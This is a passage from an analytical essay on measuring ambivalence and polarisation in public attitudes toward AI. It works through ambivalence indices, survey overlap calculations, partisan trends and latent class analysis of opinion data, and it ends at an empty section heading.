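Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, distinguish "objective" ambivalence, which a researcher infers, from "subjective" ambivalence, which a person feels. Researchers infer ambivalence when someone gives high ratings to both the good and the bad in a thing. To measure the felt kind, they ask whether the person feels conflicted, mixed or indecisive. A person can show one kind without the other. A doctor might rate both AI's promise and its dangers at 4, conclude that hospitals should use it and armies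 should not, and feel no conflict.

### Turning two ratings into one score

Several formulas combine the two ratings into a measure of inferred ambivalence. The most common is Griffin's index, which Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published in 1995. If P is the strength of the positive rating and N the strength of the negative one, the index is

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part is the average strength of the two feelings, and the second subtracts the gap between them. A person therefore scores high only if both feelings are strong and close to equal.

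Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora each rate their hopes and their fears about AI from 0 to 4. Ana has strong hopes and nearly as strong fears (4 and 3), Ben feels little of either (1 and 1), and Cora has strong hopes and slight fears (4 and 1). Subtracting the gap between the two ratings from their average gives Ana a score of 2.5 (3.5 − 1), Ben 1 (1 − 0) and Cora −0.5 (2.5 − 3).

Kalman Kaplan's older formula, from 1972, subtracts the gap between the two ratings from their total, which always gives twice the weaker rating. Ana scores 6, while Ben and Cora both score 2. The formula thus gives a lukewarm person and an enthusiast with one doubt the same ambivalence score, because the stronger feeling doesn't affect the result.

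Priester and Petty wanted a formula that predicts how torn people feel. They asked 323 psychology students to rate their positive and negative reactions to subjects that included legal abortion, a tabloid newspaper and their own mothers, each from 0 to 10. About half an hour before or after, the students rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt about the same subjects. When the weaker of the two reactions was 0 or 1, students felt less torn the stronger the other reaction was. When the weaker reaction was above 1, the strength of the other no longer mattered. Two experiments in which the researchers described invented people with varying numbers of good and bad traits showed the same pattern.

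Their threshold formula builds this in. Let C be the weaker rating plus 1, and D the stronger rating plus 1. The score is

5 × C^0.4 − D^(1/C)

Because of the power of 0.4, each extra unit of conflict adds less than the one before. The exponent 1/C shrinks as conflict grows, so the dominant feeling gradually stops affecting the score. For Ana, C is 4 and D is 5, so the score is 8.7 − 1.5 = 7.2.

| Person | Positive, negative | Griffin | Kaplan | Threshold |
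|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Ben | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Cora | 4, 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.4 |

The formulas use different units, so only the ranking within each column is meaningful. All three rank Ana first, but they differ on Cora and Ben, and on people with no feelings at all. Someone who rates both sides 0 scores 0 on Griffin's index, which is above Cora, and 4 on the threshold formula, which is just below her. A country's average score could therefore rise because people had become more torn or because they had lost interest. Counting the people who rate both sides highly avoids this problem.

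*Ambivalence versus Valence* raises a related difficulty when most people lean the same way. For anyone whose fears outweigh their hopes, Griffin's index reduces to 1.5P − 0.5N, so in a mostly worried public, people with high scores will tend to be the more hopeful ones. If they also favour public spending on AI, the reason may be hope rather than ambivalence. The article recommends entering the two ratings separately in a regression, which estimates what each contributes when the other stays the same.

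The formulas match felt ambivalence about equally well. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, gave 100 German students lists of good and bad traits describing a fictitious person. Scores from Griffin's index had a correlation of 0.62 with how mixed the students said they felt, compared with 0.57 for Kaplan's formula and 0.54 for the threshold formula, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Priester and Petty's first study found correlations of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.42, respectively. Even a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in felt ambivalence, so two high ratings suggest that a person feels torn but are far from proving it.

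### Inferring conflict from unpredictable answers

Many older surveys did not ask for separate positive and negative ratings. In the 1990s the political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm developed a way to look for ambivalence in ordinary yes-or-no answers. They described it in a working paper (Alvarez and Brehm 1993), in *When Core Beliefs Collide*, and in a 1995 article on abortion. They reasoned that people's answers should be harder to predict when their principles conflict. Someone who believes both that women should control their own bodies and that life begins at conception has reasons to say both yes and no.

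Alvarez and Brehm's method, heteroskedastic probit, estimates a lean and a spread for each respondent. The lean, m, is how far the person's beliefs push them towards yes, and the spread, s, is how much their answer varies around that lean. The probability of a yes is Φ(m/s), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An ordinary probit model assumes that everyone has the same spread, but Alvarez and Brehm let it depend on how much a person's values conflict and on other traits.

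If three people all lean towards yes by m = 1 but have spreads of 1, 2 and 4, their chances of answering yes are 84%, 69% and 60%. With the same lean, a larger spread moves answers closer to a coin toss. Alvarez and Brehm applied the model to abortion questions in the 1988 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, and found the pattern they expected.

A wide spread of answers could equally come from ignorance, so the method has to distinguish ignorance from ambivalence. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, did this using how well informed people were. Uncertain people become more predictable as they learn more, but ambivalent people do not, because learning more about two principles doesn't remove the choice between them. They concluded that answers on racial policy varied because people were uncertain, not ambivalent. Since the method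 doesn't find ambivalence on every issue, its finding of ambivalence on abortion is more credible.

An AI version could ask people how much they value technical progress and human control, how much they know about AI, and whether they support a pause in AI development. If well-informed people who value both are still hard to predict on the pause question, conflict between the two values is a likely reason. But anything the analyst leaves out of the model can also make people look unpredictable. And because the method describes types of people, it can't identify which individual respondents are torn.

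### Separate ratings of AI

Psychologists who study AI have mostly asked people directly about each side. The best-known questionnaire of this kind is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway introduced in 2020. Part of it measures positive attitudes and part measures negative ones. Schepman and Rodway (2022) tested that division in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* using confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers group together as the researchers expect. The answers fell into a positive and a negative group. A single group should have been enough if hope and fear were simply opposite ends of one attitude.

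Other questionnaires have the same two-part form. The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* has eight positive and eight negative questions, chosen from 96 candidates tested on 604 American adults. *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity* (Hitsuwari and Takano, 2025) measured acceptance and fear of AI separately among 554 people in Japan. People who feared AI more tended to accept it less, but the link was weak. With attitudes to ambiguity held constant, people one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher in fear were on average a quarter of a standard deviation lower in acceptance.

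These results show that how much someone fears AI is a fairly weak predictor of how much they welcome it, but they don't show how many people feel both strongly. Flanders and Nungsari also cite work by Stein and colleagues, who measure attitudes to AI as one general disposition, so psychologists don't all agree on dividing those attitudes into two parts.

For two larger surveys, we can calculate the minimum share of people who hold both views. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,002 UK adults from December 2025. In it, 77.3% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 69.6% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. These shares add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% must have agreed with both.

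The true figure is probably not much higher than that minimum. If enthusiasm and worry were unrelated, 77.3% of the 69.6% who were worried would also be enthusiastic, or about 54% of the whole sample. But the two are somewhat negatively related. After adjustment for age, sex, education and politics, people who used chatbots at least weekly had nearly seven times the odds of being enthusiastic and about a third of the odds of being worried, compared with other people. The overlap is therefore probably between 47% and 54%. Enock and Margetts have published the anonymised answers, so an analyst could count the overlap exactly.

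The same respondents also placed themselves on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The average was 56.7 and the median 60. A newspaper that had only the slider results would report that the country was mildly favourable towards AI and miss that about half of it was both enthusiastic and worried.

The sample is probably more favourable to chatbots than the general public is. The respondents were volunteers from an online research platform, and 92.7% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Heavy users are more enthusiastic but also less worried, so the two distortions partly cancel out when the percentages are added to find the minimum overlap. That minimum still depends on who answers and how pollsters word the questions. Enock and Margetts quote a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing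 Institute in which 63% of the UK public saw chatbots as beneficial and 47% were concerned about their use. Those figures guarantee only that at least 10% held both views.

The University of Wisconsin surveyed Americans in October 2025, and *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey in full. Respondents rated how risky, and then how beneficial, AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very". The table counts answers of "somewhat" or above as seeing some risk or benefit, and only the top two answers as seeing a high level of it.

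| AI's effect on | Some risk | Some benefit | At least this many see both | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 85.6% | 75.0% | 60.6% | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 76.9% | 73.4% | 50.3% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| The respondent | 58.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 25.3% |

At least three in five Americans, then, expect AI to bring society both some risk and some benefit. This is the best evidence for the second explanation, because it comes from a large national sample and both questions are about AI's effect on society. But the shares who see high risk and high benefit to society add up to only 74.1%, so it is possible that nobody sees both. At most 25.5% could, because only 25.5% see high benefit. In the UK survey, 35.3% strongly agreed that they were enthusiastic and 30.8% strongly agreed that they were worried, so at most 30.8% can have strongly agreed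 with both.

Most of the overlap could therefore consist of people with mild views. Someone who answers "somewhat risky" and "somewhat beneficial" might be a moderate, or might be unsure and choosing a safe answer. Many people see two sides to a technology, but fewer must feel both strong hope and strong fear. Based on these surveys, the share of Americans who do could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. Neither survey asked people whether they felt torn. Few studies seem to measure ambivalence about AI itself, although Stapels and Eyssel cite a 2019 conference paper by Maier, Jussupow and Heinzl on physicians.

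### What Pew's middle answer contains

The most quoted evidence that the public is torn is a June 2026 Pew poll in which 37% of Americans said AI in daily life made them feel equally concerned and excited. Commentators readily call people who give this answer ambivalent, as SF Magazine's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI* did with the 45% who gave it in 2021.

Some people who chose the middle answer surely do feel both concern and excitement. But that answer means only that the two feelings are equal, whether strong, mild or absent. Pew Research Center offered no "neither" option, so an indifferent person had to choose the middle answer, pick a side or skip the question, and only 1% skipped it. Pew also left out "not sure", an answer that 14% chose when the same survey asked about AI and jobs. If as many people were unsure how they felt about AI in daily life, and all of them chose the middle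 answer, only 23% would be left who felt concern and excitement equally. That is an extreme case, since some unsure people will have picked a side.

The middle answer also misses many ambivalent people. Ana, with feelings of 4 and 3, is the most ambivalent of the three people in the example by every formula. If her stronger feeling were fear, she would tell Pew she was more concerned than excited, and Pew would count her among the 52%. Ben, who barely cares, would choose the middle answer. The share of ambivalent Americans could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

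This also affects how to read the trend. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the middle answer fell from 46% to 36% and the "more excited" answer from 15% to 10%, while concern rose by 14 points. This need not mean that many people became pessimistic, because a person whose hope and fear both stood at 3 needs only a little more worry to change answers and may be as hopeful as before. Pew's question can't distinguish that person from someone whose excitement has vanished, but separate questions about concern and excitement would.

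### People who see danger and approve anyway

If fear and approval were opposites, people who see more risk in AI would oppose its uses more. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this for military AI, using answers Ipsos collected in January 2026 from 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries.

The researchers measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI separately, with four questions on each, answered on seven-point scales. The risk questions covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. One of the benefit questions asked whether AI would help humanity deal with existential threats. Respondents then judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy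 units with no human involved.

Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that people who saw more risk would support military AI less. Instead, each extra point on the risk scale went with 0.10 points more support on a seven-point scale, with perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other factors held constant. This effect is small, since moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top would add only 0.6 points. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support. The link between risk and support was also positive for the fully autonomous weapon, which people in every country liked least.

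Jungherr and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who think AI is dangerous may fear that rival countries will build AI weapons, and so want their own army to have them. Or a high risk rating may show that someone considers AI an important technology, for good and ill. Either reason would allow the same person to fear AI and favour using it. The researchers say their survey, taken at a single point in time, can't distinguish between these interpretations.

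A more mundane possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would push the link between risk and support upwards. Another result hints at this habit. People with more confidence in international rules also supported military AI more, again by 0.10 points, though the researchers had expected them to support it less. But the habit can't explain everything, because respondents did tell the questions apart. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were clearly less willing to accept the fully autonomous weapon.

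### Could people simply be agreeing with everything?

Yes-saying is a more serious problem for the surveys that count overlaps, because a person who agrees with every statement looks the same as an ambivalent one. It may have affected the Japanese study, where people who favoured clear-cut, absolute answers scored higher on both acceptance and fear of AI. One would expect such people to pick a side, so they may have been agreeing more with statements of all kinds.

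For the UK survey, the overlap rule shows how much yes-saying it would take to explain the result. Suppose s% of the sample agree with anything. Among everyone else, 77.3 − s points are enthusiastic and 69.6 − s points are worried, and this group makes up 100 − s points of the sample. The overlap that remains guaranteed is

(77.3 − s) + (69.6 − s) − (100 − s) = 46.9 − s

Yes-sayers would have to make up almost 47% of the UK sample to account for the whole overlap between enthusiasm and worry. In Schuman and Presser's experiment on the causes of crime, at least 17% of people would have agreed with two opposite statements. If 17% of the UK sample were yes-sayers, at least 30% would still be both enthusiastic and worried. The true rate of yes-saying could be higher than 17%, but hardly anyone thinks it reaches half the public.

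Regular chatbot users are more enthusiastic about AI than other people, and less worried. If they were inclined to agree with everything, they would be more worried too. Some people in each group may still tend to agree with any statement, but this pattern also shows that the two statements measured different opinions.

The Wisconsin survey is less exposed to this problem because it asked people how risky and how beneficial AI would be, rather than whether they agreed with a statement. But unsure or hurried respondents could tick "somewhat" both times, and 37.0% chose it for risk to society and 49.5% for benefit. A pollster could guard against this by asking people afterwards what risks and benefits they had in mind, because the answers of those who could name both would be hard to dismiss.

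### One technology or several?

The other main objection is that people may be thinking of different things when they report hope and fear. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% saw a high risk to society and 24.1% a high risk to themselves. A retired accountant who fears for young people's jobs and enjoys her chatbot is judging AI's effect on them and its effect on her, and she isn't ambivalent about either.

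This probably accounts for part of the apparent contradiction in the news, where polls about daily life appear alongside polls about humanity. It can't account for the 60.6% minimum, which comes from comparing only answers about the risk and benefit to society. It also doesn't account for the 27% or more who expect AI to bring both some risk and some benefit to themselves.

A stronger form of the objection is that "AI" covers many technologies, so a person can be hopeful about one and afraid of another even within a single question about society. In the survey that first tested Schepman and Rodway's scale, respondents viewed AI favourably for tasks that involve large amounts of data, such as astronomy, and unfavourably for tasks that call for human judgement, such as psychological counselling. Someone with these views would report both hope and fear about AI in general but could still have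 a firm opinion about each use.

Whether to call that ambivalence depends on what the pollster wants to know. These people have mixed views of AI as a whole, so a poll that makes them choose for or against it will misrepresent them. They may not feel torn over a particular law, however. The UK survey partly meets the objection by asking only about chatbots, and its guaranteed overlap is still large. But a chatbot has many uses, and someone can like it for drafting letters and worry about it as a companion for teenagers.

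Someone who sees some risk to society may not believe that AI could end the human race, and people who expect both risks and benefits may mostly be thinking of lost jobs and faster medical research. The second explanation predicts that many people who fear human extinction also have strong hopes for AI or think the warnings are exaggerated. A pollster could test this by asking the same people how seriously they take the threat to humanity, how much good they expect from AI and how torn they feel between the two.

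## Third explanation: different people hold the two views

Polls can show both alarm and indifference even if no one has mixed feelings. For example, a nurse who has read warnings about AI for years might believe it could end in disaster, while her brother, a builder, thinks AI is a bubble. Each would answer a pollster without hesitation and give the same answer a month later. A poll of the two would find 50% alarmed and 50% unworried, which a commentator might mistake for public indecision.

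The September polls are consistent with this explanation. By the overlap rule, the Politico respondents who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and those who said the warnings were marketing could be entirely separate people. Americans are divided in roughly this way on abortion and gun control, and that isn't usually taken as a sign of confusion. This explanation also doesn't require respondents to improvise their answers or feel torn.

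This explanation holds only if the alarmed and the unworried are different people, and each group has consistent views across several questions. Researchers have looked for such groups by comparing familiar categories of people, such as liberals or the over-65s, and by searching survey answers for groups that were not defined in advance.

### Liberals and conservatives

In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults whom YouGov (2023) surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, as were 43% of 1,989 respondents that November. Ideology made almost no difference to this fear in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. By mid-September 2026, the figures were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

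Other polls show Democrats catching up with Republicans in concern about AI and then passing them. Republicans had been the more concerned party on Pew's question about AI in daily life since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level, according to a Pew analysis reprinted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Early in 2026, YouGov found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to worry that some technology would end humanity. In late September, YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties in the share who called AI's risks very serious, with independents in between at 45%.

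| Date | Answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| By mid-September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
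| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

The rows ask different things, and ideology isn't the same as party, so only the 2023 and mid-September 2026 rows compare like with like.

People often take their views on unfamiliar issues from party leaders, so leaders may have opened the gap between the parties. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. That remark can't have opened the gap, because the nine-point difference was already months old and YouGov's new figures by ideology were online by the next day. But the parties had taken different sides on AI policy well before then. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, five months before Pew found the parties level.

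The timing therefore allows for some influence from party leaders. But if conservatives had learned from Trump to dismiss the danger, their concern should have fallen, and it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Nearly all the change came from liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points. They may have been reacting against an administration friendly to AI companies, or to news about the technology that conservatives discounted. Because YouGov polled separate samples, some of the change could also come from people who changed how they describe their politics.

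Ideology accounts for about 3% of the variation in answers in the 2026 figures, assuming a sample with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. This percentage is the variance between the two groups divided by the variance among all individuals. If a share p of people give a certain answer, the variance of that answer is p(1 − p). The overall share in this sample is 52.5%, so the total variance is 0.249. Each group lies 8.5 points from that average, so the variance between the groups is 0.085², or 0.007. The same calculation gives less than 0.1% for 2023, and it would give 100% if all liberals gave one answer and all conservatives gave the other.

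A 17-point gap matters a great deal in politics, even though it corresponds to a share of only 3%. Someone who guessed "concerned" for every respondent in this sample would be right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each person's ideology and guessing "concerned" only for liberals would raise that to 58.5%. The party gap on very serious risks is wider, but a similar calculation for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans still gives a share of only about 6%.

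### Age, sex, education and use

Other demographic groups also differ, but seldom in ways that divide people into the worried and the calm. Young and college-educated Americans use AI the most. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 had used it, against 52% of those aged 65 and over, and 73% of college graduates, against 60% of other adults. Yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that young adults' excitement has fallen as their worry has grown. Graduates are the group most worried about losing jobs to AI, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, although half of them use AI tools regularly.

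Higher earners, by contrast, were more hopeful. In Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning less than $50,000. Graduates tend to earn more, so well-paid, educated workers appear as the anxious group in one poll and the hopeful group in the other. Polls that divide workers by income or by degree can't show whether the same professionals hold both views or different professionals hold each.

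The effect of using AI is even harder to determine. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the British survey of December 2025, weekly chatbot users had about a third of the odds of being worried. The results may differ because the British question concerned chatbots' risks in general. The users had also changed, since people who used AI often in early 2023 were probably more likely than most to follow the debate about it. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal Americans, who are now the more frightened group.

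Men use AI more than women do for many purposes. In mid-2025, YouGov found that 31% of men and 20% of women had used it to draft or proofread writing. Women tend to be slightly more worried. When the research group Clearer Thinking tried to predict people's overall concern about AI from their personal characteristics, only being a woman and being spiritual made more than a negligible difference. All the characteristics together accounted for 8% of the variation in concern. Political alignment had no significant effect, which is closer to YouGov's 2023 results than to its 2026 ones.

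Rice and Wu (2025) had much more information, from a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across those economies. The analysis considered sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions, support for science, use of science news and the economy each person lived in. Together, these factors explained 14% or 19% of the variation in opinion, depending on the statistical model, leaving at least four-fifths unexplained.

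Some reactions to AI risk hardly differ between demographic groups. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. If alarmed and unworried camps exist, they must cut across the categories that pollsters usually report.

### How analysts find hidden groups

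Latent class analysis infers groups of respondents from similar patterns of answers instead of starting with categories. The analyst assumes that the population consists of a few of these unobserved groups, called latent classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. The analyst also assumes that, within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another, so any association between the questions comes from the mixture of classes.

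The model contains a weight for each class, which is its share of the population, and a probability for each answer within each class. To get the probability of a particular pattern of answers, the analyst multiplies the answer probabilities within each class, multiplies the result by the class's weight, and adds up the classes. For two classes with weights w₁ and w₂, that is

P(pattern) = w₁ × P(pattern in class 1) + w₂ × P(pattern in class 2)

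Suppose 60% of people are alarmed about AI and 40% are unworried, and a pollster asks whether AI threatens humanity and whether the fears are overblown. Among the alarmed, 90% agree that AI is a threat and 20% agree that the fears are overblown. Among the unworried, 20% agree that AI is a threat and 80% agree that the fears are overblown. Alarmed people who agree only that AI is a threat then make up 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43.2% of the population.

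| Agree with | Alarmed | Unworried | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "AI threatens humanity" | 432 | 16 | 448 |
| Only "the fears are overblown" | 12 | 256 | 268 |
| Both | 108 | 64 | 172 |
| Neither | 48 | 64 | 112 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A real analyst sees only the last column and has to estimate the weights and probabilities from it. The usual method, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starts with random guesses for both. It uses them to calculate how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, re-estimates the weights and probabilities from those results, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. With the true values in the example, a person who agrees only that AI is a threat has a 96% chance of being alarmed (432 out of 448), and a person who agrees with both statements has a 63% chance (108 out of 172). The expected number of alarmed people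 is then 432 + 12 + 108 + 48 = 600, which gives a weight of 60% again, so the algorithm stops there. A bad starting guess can lead to a poorer solution, so analysts run the algorithm from many different starting points.

Two questions aren't enough to recover the classes, however. The last column has only three independent numbers, since its total is fixed, while the model has five unknowns (one weight and four probabilities). Other classes would therefore produce exactly the same column. For example, half the population could be alarmed, with 98% of them seeing a threat and 16% calling the fears overblown, while in the other half 26% see a threat and 72% call the fears overblown. Recovering two classes requires at least three yes-or-no questions, and real studies use more.

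*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analyses 5,255 people's answers to nine questions that Pew put to a national sample of Americans in August 2024. Six questions measured concern about specific problems, such as biased decisions, misuse of personal information and job losses. The others covered excitement, trust and regulation. The respondents gave 3,197 different combinations of answers, so most combinations came from only one or two people. The paper uses a model to reduce these combinations to a few types.

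Analysts also have to choose the number of classes. Adding a class always improves the fit, at least slightly, so they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of unknowns) × ln(sample size)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model predicts the answers, and a lower BIC is better. In Rafe and colleagues' model, each extra class adds 31 unknowns and so a penalty of about 266 points. Going from four classes to five improved the log-likelihood term by about 950 points, so the BIC fell by nearly 700. It kept falling up to seven classes, the most they tried.

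Analysts also look at entropy, which in this method runs from 0, when everyone's class is completely uncertain, to 1, when everyone's class is certain. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80. The invented example scores only 0.56, because people who agree with both statements or with neither are hard to place. Rafe and colleagues' four-class model scored 0.82 and their five-class model 0.84. They made a reasonable judgement to keep four classes, because the gains had slowed and the smallest of five classes would have held only 1.5% of the sample.

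### What the classes look like

*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022), the best-known segmentation of American opinion on AI, applied latent class analysis to a national sample of 2,700 adults surveyed in February and March 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Five were benefits, including a stronger economy and better health, and five were risks, including lost jobs, worse inequality and a threat to personal liberties.

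The analysis produced five classes, whose sizes Bao (2022) reports in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. The largest, the negative class, expected more risk than benefit. Ambivalent people expected high levels of both, and tepid people expected slightly more benefit than risk. The other two classes were small: ambiguous people expected moderate levels of both, and indifferent people expected low levels of both. Bao then asked American scientists who had published on AI the same questions and found five classes among them too.

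| What people expected from AI | US public, 2020 | AI scientists, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, low benefit | 33% | 21% |
| High risk, high benefit | 29% | 41% |
| Low risk, high benefit | None | 23% |
| Slightly more benefit than risk | 24% | None |
| Moderate risk and benefit | 8% | 9% |
| Low risk and benefit | 7% | 6% |

Only the scientists included a confident group. If the public were split into an alarmed camp and a confident one, the first column should show a confident group too. A third of the public was firmly negative, but the people on the other side were only lukewarm. Small differences between the columns mean little because, as Bao warns, the two surveys took place two years apart and the class labels come from separate analyses, but the public's lack of a confident group is a larger difference.

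Rafe and colleagues' classes, from 2024, are similarly lopsided. The largest, 42.8% of Americans, mostly answered "very concerned" to the six questions about specific problems, and another 29.1% were extremely alarmed. A further 17.5% were typically "somewhat concerned". Only the remaining 10.6% showed much enthusiasm. About 44% of them were more excited than concerned, and on each of the six problems roughly half were not too concerned or not concerned at all.

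Together, these studies find a large alarmed group and a small unworried one, yet about a quarter of respondents in the September 2026 polls dismissed the threat to humanity. The results most likely differ because neither study included a question about human extinction. Someone who is very worried about privacy and job losses but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense would count as alarmed in these studies and as unworried in Politico's poll.

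Beliefs about AI's effect on the economy divide people more evenly. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro et al., 2026) describes a November 2023 YouGov survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, which asked whether AI would replace or assist workers and how it would affect wages and hiring. The paper identifies four classes of respondents: complementers, who expect AI to assist workers; substituters, who expect it to replace them; skeptics, who doubt that it will have the promised effects; and uncertains. Substituters were more likely to favour immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI.

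Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that these classes also followed party lines. So beliefs about AI and work differed by party in a year when fear of extinction barely did. Politicians' beliefs also differ from voters'. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the politicians most often expected AI to assist workers, while the citizens were more likely to expect it to replace them. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the make-up of the two groups.

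Market researchers have also sorted people into types, usually with less detail about the method. The number of types depends heavily on the researcher and the questions asked. YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?*, from 2024, divides Americans into AI optimists (37%), abstainers (34%) and the "AI ignorant" (29%). Diffusion's *UK Compass* sorted 2,911 British adults surveyed in December 2025 into six "mindsets", based on how concerned and excited they were, whom they expected to win and lose, and whether they thought change was too fast. Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes* groups the state's voters in a similar way.

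### Types, or slices of a continuum?

That variety gives some support to the main objection to the method, that it will divide people into types whether or not types exist. Height varies continuously, yet a program told to find three classes in height data would still sort people into short, medium and tall.

Rafe and colleagues' results look partly like this. Three of their four classes are somewhat, very and extremely concerned, which are positions on one scale. The BIC kept falling as they added classes, as one would expect if the model were cutting a continuous range of worry into finer slices. The more concerned a class was about AI, the more serious its members considered speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on local roads. Rafe and colleagues see this as a sign of a worldview that shapes how people perceive danger in general. It could equally reflect a habit of choosing strong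 answers. In either case, the classes are not specifically camps in an argument about AI.

Defenders of latent classes can point to Bao and colleagues' study, in which the negative and ambivalent classes both expected high risks but differed sharply in the benefits they expected. A single scale of worry can't capture that difference, so people in the study vary in at least two ways. Still, they might vary continuously in both, in which case the classes would only divide up a continuous range of views. Showing that the classes are distinct types would take evidence that few people hold the combinations of views in between, which class sizes don't provide.

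### Profiles built without questions about AI

A second objection is that groups built from people's answers about AI are bound to differ on AI. If a program sorts people by how worried they are, one group will be more worried than another whether or not opposed publics exist. Researchers would have better evidence of opposed publics if they formed the groups from something else and then compared their opinions of AI.

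Flanders and Nungsari grouped World Values Survey respondents from 24 countries using 243 variables, leaving out the question about AI. The variables covered matters such as religion, family morality, trust in institutions, immigration and political participation. A program compressed them into ten dimensions and grouped respondents who were close together on them, and the researchers settled on eleven profiles. They then looked at what people in each profile thought of AI, using the 33,803 respondents who had called it good or bad.

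The profiles barely differed. Religious social traditionalists were the least favourable, with 49.1% thinking AI good for humanity. The most favourable, at 62.2%, were secular people with liberal views on private life and weak trust in institutions. Three other religious profiles came within two points of 62.2%, so more religious profiles weren't consistently less favourable. Differences between profiles accounted for 0.70% of the variation in opinion, and the rest was disagreement between people in the same profile.

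Flanders and Nungsari tested whether this result depended on how they drew the groups, and found that the groups were unstable. When they changed technical settings, the agreement between the old and new groupings was between 0.43 and 0.68, on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. When they rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers from each country, the favourable share ranged from 50.5% to 67.6%, but the profiles still accounted for at most about 1% of the variation. Another analysis may produce different groups, but they will probably still explain little of the variation.

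The belief that science and technology make the world better did predict opinions of AI in most places. Among secular, cosmopolitan liberals, people one standard deviation higher on this belief were about 17 points more likely to call AI good. Among religious people who were active in associations, the difference was about 5 points. So part of the disagreement within each profile follows people's general faith in progress.

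The study is strong evidence against the idea that alarm and calm belong to existing social groups, but it leaves some possibilities open. It left out political party, because party codes differ from country to country, so it could not have detected a purely partisan divide in the United States. Interviews began in 2024 and 2025, probably too early to catch most of the change among American liberals. Respondents were also asked whether AI is good or bad overall, not about extinction. There could still be many alarmed people and many unworried people, spread across every social group. Different people would then hold the two views, as the third explanation claims, but a politician could not identify them by religion or income.

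### When one of the groups is ambivalent

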